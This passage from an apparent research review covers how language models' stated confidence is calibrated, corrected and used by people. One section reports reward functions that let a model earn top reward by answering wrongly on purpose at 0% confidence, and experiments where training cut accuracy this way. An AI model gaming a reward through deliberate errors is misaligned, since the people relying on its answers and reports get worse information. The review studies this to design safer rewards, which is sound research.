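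Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, make the strongest claim against stated confidence. They report that models are most confident when they fabricate. They tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the OLMo, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. In the main experiment, half of the 200 questions had known answers, and the rest had none because they were about the future or about invented people, diseases, events and citations. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36, well below the 0.5 expected by chance.

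The paper gives too little detail to support a general rule about whether stated confidence tracks correctness. It describes asking "How confident are you in this answer?" but does not give the scale, the method for turning replies into numbers, or the average confidence for each kind of question.

Another difficulty is that the paper's methods define the AUROC as how well a signal separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A model that replies "No such syndrome exists, and I am certain of that" has handled an unanswerable question correctly, but its high confidence would lower the AUROC. The models handled 75.8% of the 800 cases correctly, and only 400 had a known answer, so they must have handled at least 206 of the 400 unanswerable ones correctly. If Mason and Anand measured stated confidence the same way, part of the inversion reflects justified certainty.

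Mason and Anand also offer a proof that a supervisor who sees only a model's text can't verify its honesty. Their example is a question about a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto. An honest model should answer if the study exists and abstain if it doesn't, but the question reads the same either way, so a model that sees nothing else can't do both. The argument is valid on its assumptions, but it omits the fact that training gives a model some evidence about which studies exist. It also doesn't imply inverted confidence. If text carried no information, the AUROC would be 0.5. A reliable AUROC of 0.28 would be useful, because a supervisor could reverse the ranking, trusting the least confident answers most, and reach 0.72.

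Results from other models do not fit a general pattern of lower accuracy at higher stated confidence. The small models that Pandey and colleagues tested gave percentages that were uninformative but not inverted, and the two larger models in Meyer and colleagues' trivia test gave highly informative ones. In Sánchez's buried folder, all six models were more accurate when they stated more than 90% confidence than when they stated less. Mason and Anand tested five further models, some of them much larger, but only on the probabilities behind their text. Their finding is best read as a warning about small models and questions with false premises.

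### From exam questions to a tripped pump

None of the studies in this section asked a model to diagnose a fault in a plant, an aircraft or a computer network. Yang and Wang's engineering tests come closest, but their penalty prompt tested only whether a model acts on a confidence threshold and did not collect a confidence percentage for each answer.

The finance audit resembles fault diagnosis in that the model has to find a few relevant records among many irrelevant ones. But the answers to the audit's questions were in the folder, while an event log may not contain the cause of a trip. Models handle missing evidence less reliably than evidence that is hard to find.

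A plant could instead test a model on the plant's own closed incidents, where a repair has already confirmed the cause. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the diagnoses above a chosen cut-off for stated confidence are wrong, the plant would need 59 such diagnoses without an error. If one were wrong, it would need 93 in total.

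## What makes stated confidence more accurate?

Developers can train a model to state more accurate confidence percentages. Users can correct the percentages afterwards, or replace them with another signal such as agreement between models. Several methods bring the calibration error close to zero on questions like those used for the training or correction, but considerable error remains on unfamiliar questions. Some methods also correct the average level of confidence without making it a better guide to which answers are wrong.

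### Rewarding an honest probability

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts the squared error of the model's stated probability from that reward. This squared error is the Brier score for a single answer. If the model states a probability *q* that its answer is right, a right answer gets 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one gets −*q*².

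If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is:

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*²

This multiplies out to 2*pq* − *q*², which equals *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². For a given answer, the model earns most by stating *q* = *p*, because any other number makes the subtracted square positive. It then earns *p*², so it does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. Suppose a strainer fault has a 60% chance and a bearing fault 30%. "Strainer, 60%" earns 0.36 on average, "strainer, 95%" earns about 0.24, and "bearing, 30%" earns 0.09.

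Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets, including ones on trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science.

| Model | HotpotQA: right | ECE | AUROC | Six others: right | ECE | AUROC |
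|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On the other collections, the ordinary reward made calibration worse, while RLCR roughly halved the original error. An ECE of 0.21 is still large, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge. Outside HotpotQA, the probabilities that the trained model gave to contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%.

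Changing the reward improved calibration much more than changing the prompt. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number only reduced its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 even without that analysis.

In October 2026, Lee and Lee repeated the comparison in *RL-ARC* with three models trained on mathematics. They also tested their own variant, RL-ARC, in which the model states a separate confidence in its reasoning. Each cell gives the results for the ordinary reward, RLCR and RL-ARC, in that order.

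| Model | Maths: right (%) | Maths: ECE | Other subjects: right (%) | Other subjects: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 / 54.8 / 56.5 | 0.40 / 0.22 / 0.18 | 47.6 / 46.0 / 47.3 | 0.50 / 0.20 / 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6 / 66.0 / 66.1 | 0.32 / 0.16 / 0.15 | 47.2 / 51.0 / 51.6 | 0.48 / 0.22 / 0.17 |
| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 59.5 / 52.1 / 56.7 | 0.35 / 0.29 / 0.25 | 40.5 / 42.1 / 43.3 | 0.53 / 0.28 / 0.19 |

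RLCR lowered the Llama model's accuracy in mathematics by more than 7 points. The derivation above shows only that the best possible policy loses no accuracy, and real training may not reach that policy. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes DCPO, which trains reasoning and confidence separately because the two aims can push the model's parameters in opposite directions.

RL-ARC penalises a right answer for any gap between the two confidence levels and a wrong answer for high confidence in the reasoning. By the same calculation as before, the answer confidence that maximises expected reward is now slightly below *p*. Some of the variant's success may therefore come from lowering confidence in general, which helps when models are overconfident.

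### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

A small change to the reward can encourage deliberate errors. If the reward were only a penalty for the squared error, a model could get the maximum, 0, by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which reward functions avoid this. The table shows what an honest attempt scores under four of them.

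| Reward | Honest attempt with chance *p* | At *p* = 30% | Deliberate error at 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | *p*² | 0.09 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 2*p*² − *p* | −0.12 | 0 |
| Squared error alone | −*p*(1 − *p*) | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) | −0.31 | 0 |

Doubling the weight on the squared error gives an attempt with honestly stated confidence a negative expected reward whenever the chance of success is below 50%. With the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 65%.

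The small model Qwen2.5-3B behaved largely as this arithmetic predicts. On HotpotQA questions with paragraphs removed, the doubled weight cut accuracy from 62.7% to 53.0% on easy questions and from 21.0% to 9.6% on hard ones, compared with a reward for correctness alone. Accuracy fell to almost zero at every difficulty level on one mathematics collection but hardly changed on another. With the RLCR reward, accuracy stayed close to what the correctness-only reward produced.

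Some of the replies that exploited the reward were "Unknown" with 0% confidence. An operator asking about a pump with no log might welcome that reply, so the harm depends on whether the model answers "Unknown" or invents a cause that it rates as unlikely.

Tan and colleagues also prove that, apart from fixed bonuses, the safe rewards are weighted averages, over all confidence thresholds, of the open-rubric scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A developer can change the weights to penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence. This moved the models' bias in the intended direction in most of the experiments. However, the most cautious of these rewards also reduced accuracy on easy questions in one mathematics collection from 53% to 33%, which the theory doesn't predict.

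### Correcting the number afterwards

A user who can't retrain a model can still learn what its percentages mean. *Temperature scaling* takes held-out answers with known results and finds the single number *T* that makes the corrected confidence fit them best. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, applies it to stated confidence *c*. In terms of odds, the formula is:

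corrected odds = (*c*/(1 − *c*))^(1/*T*)

Varied is the invented model from the section on testing. Its stated confidence was 95% for 80 diagnoses, of which 82.5% were right, and 60% for another 20, of which 60% were right. With *T* = 2, the correction takes the square root of the odds. Odds of 19 to 1 become 4.36 to 1, which lowers the stated confidence from 95% to 81%. The same correction lowers 60% to 55%. The ECE drops from 0.10 to about 0.02.

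The AUROC stays at 0.605 because the correction keeps the diagnoses in the same order of confidence. Any other correction that keeps this order would also leave the AUROC unchanged.

Temperature scaling also can't turn a confidence above 50% into one below it, because any root of odds above 1 is still above 1. It therefore can't fully correct a model that is usually wrong but states high confidence. *Platt scaling* removes this limit by also multiplying the odds by a constant. Shen tested 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. One of them, Gemma 3 1B, got 25.5% of a set of school science questions right, with an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. But the model's AUROC was 0.516, so the corrected percentages mostly reflect its overall accuracy and barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

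These corrections need few labels. Shen fitted them on 200 questions per task. *Pinocchio* (2026), which estimates uncertainty with a separate tool, used Platt scaling on about 100 labelled answers to reduce the tool's ECE from 0.271 to 0.050. On subjects new to the tool, the correction restored calibration but not the lost discrimination.

A correction fitted on one kind of question can mislead on another. Shen's best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on school science and 8.94 on questions that invite common misconceptions. The first leaves a stated 95% almost unchanged, while the second turns it into 58%. A user can't tell from the 95% alone which correction applies. Weighting the labelled answers to resemble the new questions can help, but *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that the labelled set must include examples of every kind of new question, and that the chance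 of being right on each kind must not have changed. A plant can't meet the first condition for a fault it has never had.

### Teaching the model to report an internal signal

A model's internal activity can give a more accurate estimate of confidence than the percentage it writes. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates the chance that an answer is right from the model's activity just before it answers. They fitted it on 10,000 trivia questions. For Qwen3-14B, the probe had an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.015 on new questions from the same collection, compared with 0.178 for the stated confidence. On questions about less familiar names, from a collection not used to fit the probe, the probe's ECE was 0.014, compared with 0.529 for the stated confidence.

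Most users of commercial models can't read the models' internal activity, so Xi and colleagues taught the model to state the probe's estimate. They took the model's own sampled answers, replaced the confidence in each with the probe's average for that question, and trained the base version of the model on the edited answers. They compared this with other training targets and with *isotonic regression*, a correction that fits a non-decreasing step function.

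| Source of Qwen3-14B's confidence | Trivia: ECE | AUROC | Three other collections: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Isotonic correction fitted on trivia | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Training on agreement between samples | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Training on the share of samples that were right | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
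| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Training on the probe's average | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

On familiar questions, the isotonic correction calibrated the model as well as the best training method did, with far less work. Its advantage disappeared on the other collections, where the model got about a quarter of the questions right.

ConfTuner, which trains the final confidence number with a Brier penalty, was better than training on the probe at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers on unfamiliar questions. But it did not change the model's reasoning. In 28% of the replies that also stated a confidence during the reasoning, the final number differed from the earlier one by more than 20 points.

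The probe mainly detects which questions the model tends to answer correctly. Among several answers to the same question, it separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.650. It also misses errors the model makes consistently. When the model chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in every order of the options, the probe's score still averaged 0.67.

### Asking again, and asking another model

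Repeated sampling also misses those high-confidence errors, because every run draws on the same learned probabilities. Agreement among answers helps only where a model's errors vary from run to run, as many did in the tests on Apple's small model.

A different model may not share the error. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, a study led from MIT, compare a target model's answers with those of other models, using a score *s* from 0 to 1 for how similar two answers are in meaning:

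- own variation = 1 − average *s* between two answers from the target model
- total uncertainty = 1 − average *s* between an answer from the target and an answer from another model
- cross-model disagreement = total uncertainty − own variation

Suppose the target model identifies the strainer as the cause every time, while only 30% of the other models' answers do. If answers are counted as either the same or different, the target's own variation is 0 and the total uncertainty is 0.7, all of it from disagreement between models.

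The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. They compared ten answers from one model with two from each of five models, to keep the number of answers equal. Total uncertainty raised the average AUROC by 0.15 on HotpotQA and by 0.13 on translation from German. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now old, and an AUROC of 0.58 is close to chance.

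The practical gain from using total uncertainty can be modest. When the researchers discarded the most uncertain fifth of the HotpotQA answers, accuracy on the rest was 69.2% using total uncertainty and 66.2% using the target's own variation. On school mathematics, the target's own variation worked slightly better.

Disagreement between models shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. If the target is the only model that answers correctly, its answer will look the most doubtful. The method therefore worked best where the models tended to get the same questions right, and worst on summaries, which can be good in many different ways. Good explanations of a pump trip could also differ, so an operator would do better to compare the named causes than the full explanations.

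The models also need to make different mistakes. In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says that using models from different companies was the simplest way to get suitable variety, and that more complex approaches did no better. Models from different companies can still fail in the same ways, as Sánchez's finance audit showed.

### A confidence for each claim

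A single percentage can't describe a reply that combines accurate tables with an invented explanation, as Fable 5's did in that audit. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, give each claim its own number. GPT-4o-mini splits the answer into claims of at most 15 words. Each claim then gets a confidence of:

*α* × (share of sampled answers that contain the claim) + (1 − *α*) × (score from a verifier)

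The verifier can be a language model or a search, and held-out answers determine the weight *α*. The published method ends with temperature or Platt scaling of the claims' scores.

The August 2026 study's best result was an ECE of 0.006 for GPT-4o on trivia questions, compared with 0.096 for temperature scaling of whole answers. But the AUROC was lower, at 0.623 compared with 0.765, so the better-calibrated confidence scores were less useful for finding errors.

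The gain also did not hold for every model. On trivia, ECE was higher with the method than with uncorrected answers for Llama 3.1 8B (0.200 versus 0.046) and Mistral 7B (0.123 versus 0.044). These results contradict Abbasli and colleagues' statement that the method substantially reduced ECE on trivia for every model.

On questions built around false premises and misconceptions, GPT-4o was less well calibrated with the method than with temperature scaling, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.412 compared with 0.118. The model consistently made the same false claims and rated them highly. A method in which one model cross-examines another had an ECE of 0.112, probably because it looks for contradictions.

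Splitting the answer into claims adds errors. In a manual check of 50 examples, roughly 8% to 12% of claims had extraction errors, such as two assertions in one claim or a claim that made no sense outside the answer. The method also takes about six model calls per question: one to answer, one to extract the claims and about four to verify them. That count excludes the extra samples for the first term of the formula, the only term used in GPT-4o's best result.

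### Guarantees and what they withhold

*Conformal* methods use labelled examples to turn any score into a guarantee. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, study a version that deletes doubtful claims from an answer. If the user accepts a failure rate of *α*, the guarantee is:

P(every claim that remains is true) ≥ 1 − *α*

To give a 90% guarantee from 99 labelled questions, the method first finds the lowest cut-off for each question at which all the claims scoring above it are true. It then sorts the 99 cut-offs from low to high and uses the 90th. A new question's cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in that order, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than the 90th. If it is no higher, every claim for the new question that scores above the 90th cut-off is true.

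The argument assumes that the new question is *exchangeable* with the labelled ones, as if all 100 had been drawn from the same pile in random order. The 90% guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but only on average. If a fifth of a plant's trips are unusual, the method could succeed on 98% of the routine trips and 58% of the unusual ones and still meet the guarantee.

When claims are scored poorly, the user loses information. An empty answer contains no false claims, so the method can meet its target by deleting everything. Chen and colleagues tested it on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions, with reference material supplied. At high target levels, many of the filtered answers were empty or contained nothing useful. The guarantee also failed when the test questions differed from the labelled ones or when the researchers added distracting material. In the method's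 favour, small programs that check whether a text supports a claim scored claims as well as large language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

Another conformal method returns a set of possible answers, such as "strainer or bearing", that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, found that this guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. They tested eight small models on multiple-choice questions with a target of 90%. The set contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when they used the same settings for the labelled and new questions. The average fell to 63.9% when they changed only the sampling temperature or the numerical precision between the two.

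For example, suppose the model gives the strainer a probability of 70% and the bearing 30%, and calibration on the labelled questions has produced a rule that keeps every cause above 20%. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so the probabilities become 84% and 16%. The rule now drops the bearing, although the model has no new information. A user can protect against this by repeating the calibration under every likely setting and keeping the most cautious rule, though this makes the lists of causes longer.

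An operator may care more about the error rate among the answers a model is allowed to give. Shen's certificate limits that rate with 95% confidence. It uses 200 labelled questions and accounts for the user picking the cut-off after seeing the results. With a limit of 20% errors, only three of 22 combinations of model and task qualified. One of them, Qwen2.5-14B on the misconception questions, could answer 43.6% and had to leave the rest to a person. With a limit of 10%, no combination qualified.

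### What each method requires

The table compares the methods as these studies used them.

| Method | Access to the model | Labelled answers | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring-rule reward | Ability to train it | 15,000 to 20,000 | A training run, then longer answers (249 tokens instead of 92 on HotpotQA) |
| Training on a probe | Internal activity and ability to train it | 10,000 | 20 samples per training question and a training run |
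| Temperature or Platt scaling | Stated confidence | About 100 to 200, from the same kind of question | Almost none |
| Repeated sampling | Text only | None to rank answers | About ten answers per question |
| Cross-model disagreement | Text from several models | None to rank answers | About ten answers per question, plus comparisons |
| Claim-level confidence | Text only | A held-out set to tune and correct the scores | At least six calls per question |
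| Conformal filtering | Text that a program can score | A held-out set that matches actual use | Splitting and scoring each answer |

Sampling and cross-model disagreement can rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong without using labels, but the scores are not probabilities. Converting a disagreement score of 0.7 into a chance of error requires labelled answers and a correction such as Platt scaling, which can become inaccurate when the questions change.

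Few of these methods have been tested in high-stakes technical work. Corrections to confidence scores have the most direct evidence. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that Platt scaling and isotonic regression gave similar calibration errors when models revised software, while temperature scaling was generally ineffective. In scientific question answering, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that models put nearly all their probability on one token, so temperature scaling has nothing useful to rescale. Farquhar and colleagues included biomedical questions in their tests of repeated sampling. The evidence for scoring-rule rewards, probes, cross-model disagreement and claim-level confidence comes mostly from trivia, mathematics and general reading tasks. The training methods were tested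 on open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so their effect on today's leading models is unknown.

A plant that uses a commercial model can't retrain it, but it could fit Platt scaling on about a hundred closed incidents and ask another company's model about each new trip. It would have to refit the scaling whenever the provider changed the model, and the provider might change the numerical precision without announcing it.

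## How do people act on a model's stated confidence?

People can still make mistakes when a model gives a calibrated percentage. The operator with the tripped pump could miss the model's 60% figure, fail to understand that about 40 in 100 such diagnoses are wrong, or restart the pump without inspecting it. Many replies contain no percentage, so people judge the model's confidence from its prose, and experiments show that they do this badly. When a reply states a confidence level, people tend to follow it, which helps them only if the level tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

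Some researchers ask people how accurate or trustworthy an answer seems, while others record what people decide. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) draws this distinction and uses data from Rel-A.I., an experiment in which people saw an incomplete answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Ratings are weaker evidence about high-stakes work because someone can rate an answer as doubtful and still act on it.

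### What readers infer from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) introduced a way to measure the gap between a model's confidence in each answer and people's confidence in it. Model confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen option or, for short answers, its P(True) judgement of its own answer. Human confidence was a reader's estimate of the chance that the answer was right, after reading the model's explanation but without seeing the model's confidence.

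The *calibration gap* is the difference in expected calibration error between the two, and the *discrimination gap* is the difference in AUROC. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each judged 40 answers.

| Model | Questions | AUROC of model confidence | AUROC of human confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 0.746 | 0.602 |
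| GPT-4o | Short trivia answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' internal probabilities gave useful information about which answers were wrong, but readers received very little of it. Readers' calibration error was also much higher than the models', mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. When they judged GPT-3.5's answers, their calibration error was 0.289, compared with 0.292 for everyone else.

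The size of the calibration gap depends partly on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of them correctly. Readers' trust would look less excessive on questions that a model usually gets right.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while bare replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Across the three models, people believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare replies. The extra text did not help them spot errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare replies. Three paragraphs on cavitation would probably make the operator more confident in the strainer diagnosis,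 whether or not debris had clogged the strainer.

Explanations can also raise people's confidence in their own decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of questions right alone and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. Adding the AI's explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. The study was small, as its test statistics imply about 27 participants.

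In experiments by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people also trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Giving people a way to verify the information made them more sceptical.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then tested the effect of matching an explanation's wording to the model's confidence. They set two confidence cut-offs. The explanation described the model as not sure when its confidence was below the lower cut-off, "somewhat sure" when it was between the two, and "sure" when it was above the higher one.

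The researchers simulated this system using data from the second experiment, in which people saw the different wordings regardless of the model's confidence. They kept only the judgements where the wording happened to match that confidence. In this filtered set, both gaps narrowed for all three models. The evidence for better discrimination was very strong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and moderate for PaLM 2. No participant used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence, so the simulation can't show whether people would learn to rely on the wording more or stop noticing it.

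Matched wording helped people judge the model's answers, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't much help someone who has no better answer and no way to find one.

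The method also needs a model whose confidence is informative to begin with, which many models' stated percentages are not.

### What "85% confident" means to a reader

When a model states its confidence as a percentage, readers don't have to infer it from the wording, but they disagree about what the percentage measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Even a perfectly calibrated 85% misleads a reader who takes it to mean that the answer has already been checked.

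In a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot lacked confidence in health or medical advice. But asking the chatbot for a confidence level was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources.

In June 2025, the team showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong, some dangerously so. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. The screenshot had no indicator or one of five kinds: a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with confident or doubtful wording.

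On average, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong answers at 3.63. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, that difference corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55, so these readers were no better at spotting errors than those in the 2024 study. People who saw a confidence level rated answers marked high confidence at 3.77 and those marked low at 3.62. The confidence level shifted people's judgement about as much as whether the answer was right.

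The type of indicator mattered little. Plain labels led to slightly more initial trust than percentages, although most of the interviewees had preferred percentages. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the differences between indicators disappeared. Trust then fell by an average of 1.42 points for wrong answers and rose by 0.45 for right ones.

Indicators can still be useful despite that result, because the operator has to decide before the electrician opens the pump. After that, nobody needs the model's confidence. A more serious limitation is that participants only rated a screenshot and didn't have to choose a dose.

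Warren and colleagues also found that trust fell further after a high-confidence indicator than after a low one, and concluded that cautious indicators may be preferable. The larger fall may be partly because the confident indicator had raised trust higher to begin with.

### Following the label

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues measured people's decisions in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles with five options each. People answered alone, saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was presented as an AI's, but it came from a script that gave the right answer to ten of the puzzles.

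The researchers called a confidence label calibrated if it was high for correct advice or low for wrong advice, and miscalibrated if it was the reverse. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points with calibrated labels and by 2 with miscalibrated ones. Labels calibrated in this sense perfectly separate correct advice from wrong advice, which no real model's confidence does, so 20 points is an optimistic estimate of what better confidence labels could achieve.

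The study reports odds ratios for two kinds of mistake. Converted into approximate shares, they show how strongly people followed the labels:

| Advice | Confidence label | Person's first answer | Ended up wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | High | Right | About 1 in 3 |
| Wrong | Low | Right | About 1 in 8 |
| Right | High | Wrong | Just over 1 in 3 |
| Right | Low | Wrong | About 5 in 6 |

Researchers call following wrong advice *automation bias*, and Fregosi and colleagues call rejecting right advice *conservatism bias*. Misplaced labels made both more common, but the size of each increase is less certain because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels. If the puzzles with misplaced labels happened to be harder, their difficulty would explain part of the increase.

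### Wrong advice and no feedback

A model's answer can make people surer of themselves even without a confidence label. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could see answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a model the researchers chose because it got nearly all of these questions wrong.

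When nothing was at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 with the AI. People with the AI also admitted ignorance less often, declining 3% of the questions in one experiment, compared with 44% without it. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

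Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In the second study, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and declining cost nothing, so answering was worthwhile only if a person was more likely to be right than wrong. People with the AI asked for advice less often than when no money was involved, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. They still declined only 2% of the questions, so they lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about 1 cent for people without the AI.

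In these experiments, people who could have said "I don't know" instead adopted a model's guess and felt sure of it. The experiments can't show how much harm AI advice does in general, because the researchers designed the questions to make the models fail. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly.

People can learn to distrust a language model that gives wrong answers if they find out when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with a language model, which argued for an assigned answer. The researchers measured how often it persuaded them on the last question. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong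 did so 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the model's record made no reliable difference.

People relied heavily on the model at first, and relied on it less only after seeing evidence of errors. They followed the model more often than they followed a human adviser (83% compared with 65%), and conversation persuaded them more than a one-line hint did. An operator who sees the dismantled pump the next morning gets the feedback needed to adjust their reliance, but a doctor who sends a patient home may never get it.

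### Trials with doctors

Experts can check a model's answer against their own knowledge, which the lay participants in most of these experiments lacked, but this protects them only partly. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. They adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, but they also gave up a correct answer 35.4% of the time when the model was wrong.

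Citations had a large influence on these choices:

| The model's answer | Adopted correct advice | Resisted incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without a supporting citation | 34% | 92% |
| With a supporting citation | 77% | 35% |

Much like a high-confidence label, a citation made physicians more willing to accept both right and wrong advice. The comparison is between answers with and without a citation, so differences between the questions may explain part of the effect.

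Other trials found mixed benefits. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In Goh and colleagues' later trial on managing patients, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. Everett and colleagues found in 2026 that AI improved diagnosis whether physicians consulted it first or as a second opinion, but physicians using AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations, which lowered their accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

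These trials all measured clinical decisions or performance, but none of the reported results isolates the effect of showing doctors a confidence percentage. None of the participants were engineers.

*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), a randomised trial, scores physicians' confidence by the average absolute difference between their stated confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). This measure rewards overconfidence. Physicians who are right 75% of the time and honestly report 0.75 get an average error of 0.375, but their error would fall to 0.25 if they always reported 1. Under the Brier score, which averages the squared differences, the honest report has the lower error (0.19 compared with 0.25).

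### Which mistake costs more?

A misleading confidence level can make people trust an error or ignore a correct answer. Among lay people solving puzzles, ignoring correct answers was the bigger problem. In a pilot for Fregosi and colleagues' study, people working alone got about 26% of the answers right. If 26 of 100 people start with the right answer, then by the approximate shares above, the group ends up with about 5 fewer right answers when wrong advice is labeled high confidence instead of low. The loss is about 35 right answers when correct advice is labeled low confidence instead of high, because far more people start with a wrong answer that the advice could correct.

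The small 2026 study of AI explanations supports the same conclusion. The researchers told participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, yet people who saw its answers were right only 49.8% of the time. They would probably have done better by always accepting the AI's answers.

The balance is different for doctors, who are right more often to begin with. If citations caused the whole difference in the physician study, they raised the adoption of correct advice by 43 points and of incorrect advice by 57. If trusting an error does as much harm as missing a correction, citations would then help only if cases where the model can correct the doctor outnumber cases where it can mislead the doctor by more than about 4 to 3. If trusting an error does ten times as much harm, the ratio has to exceed 13 to 1.

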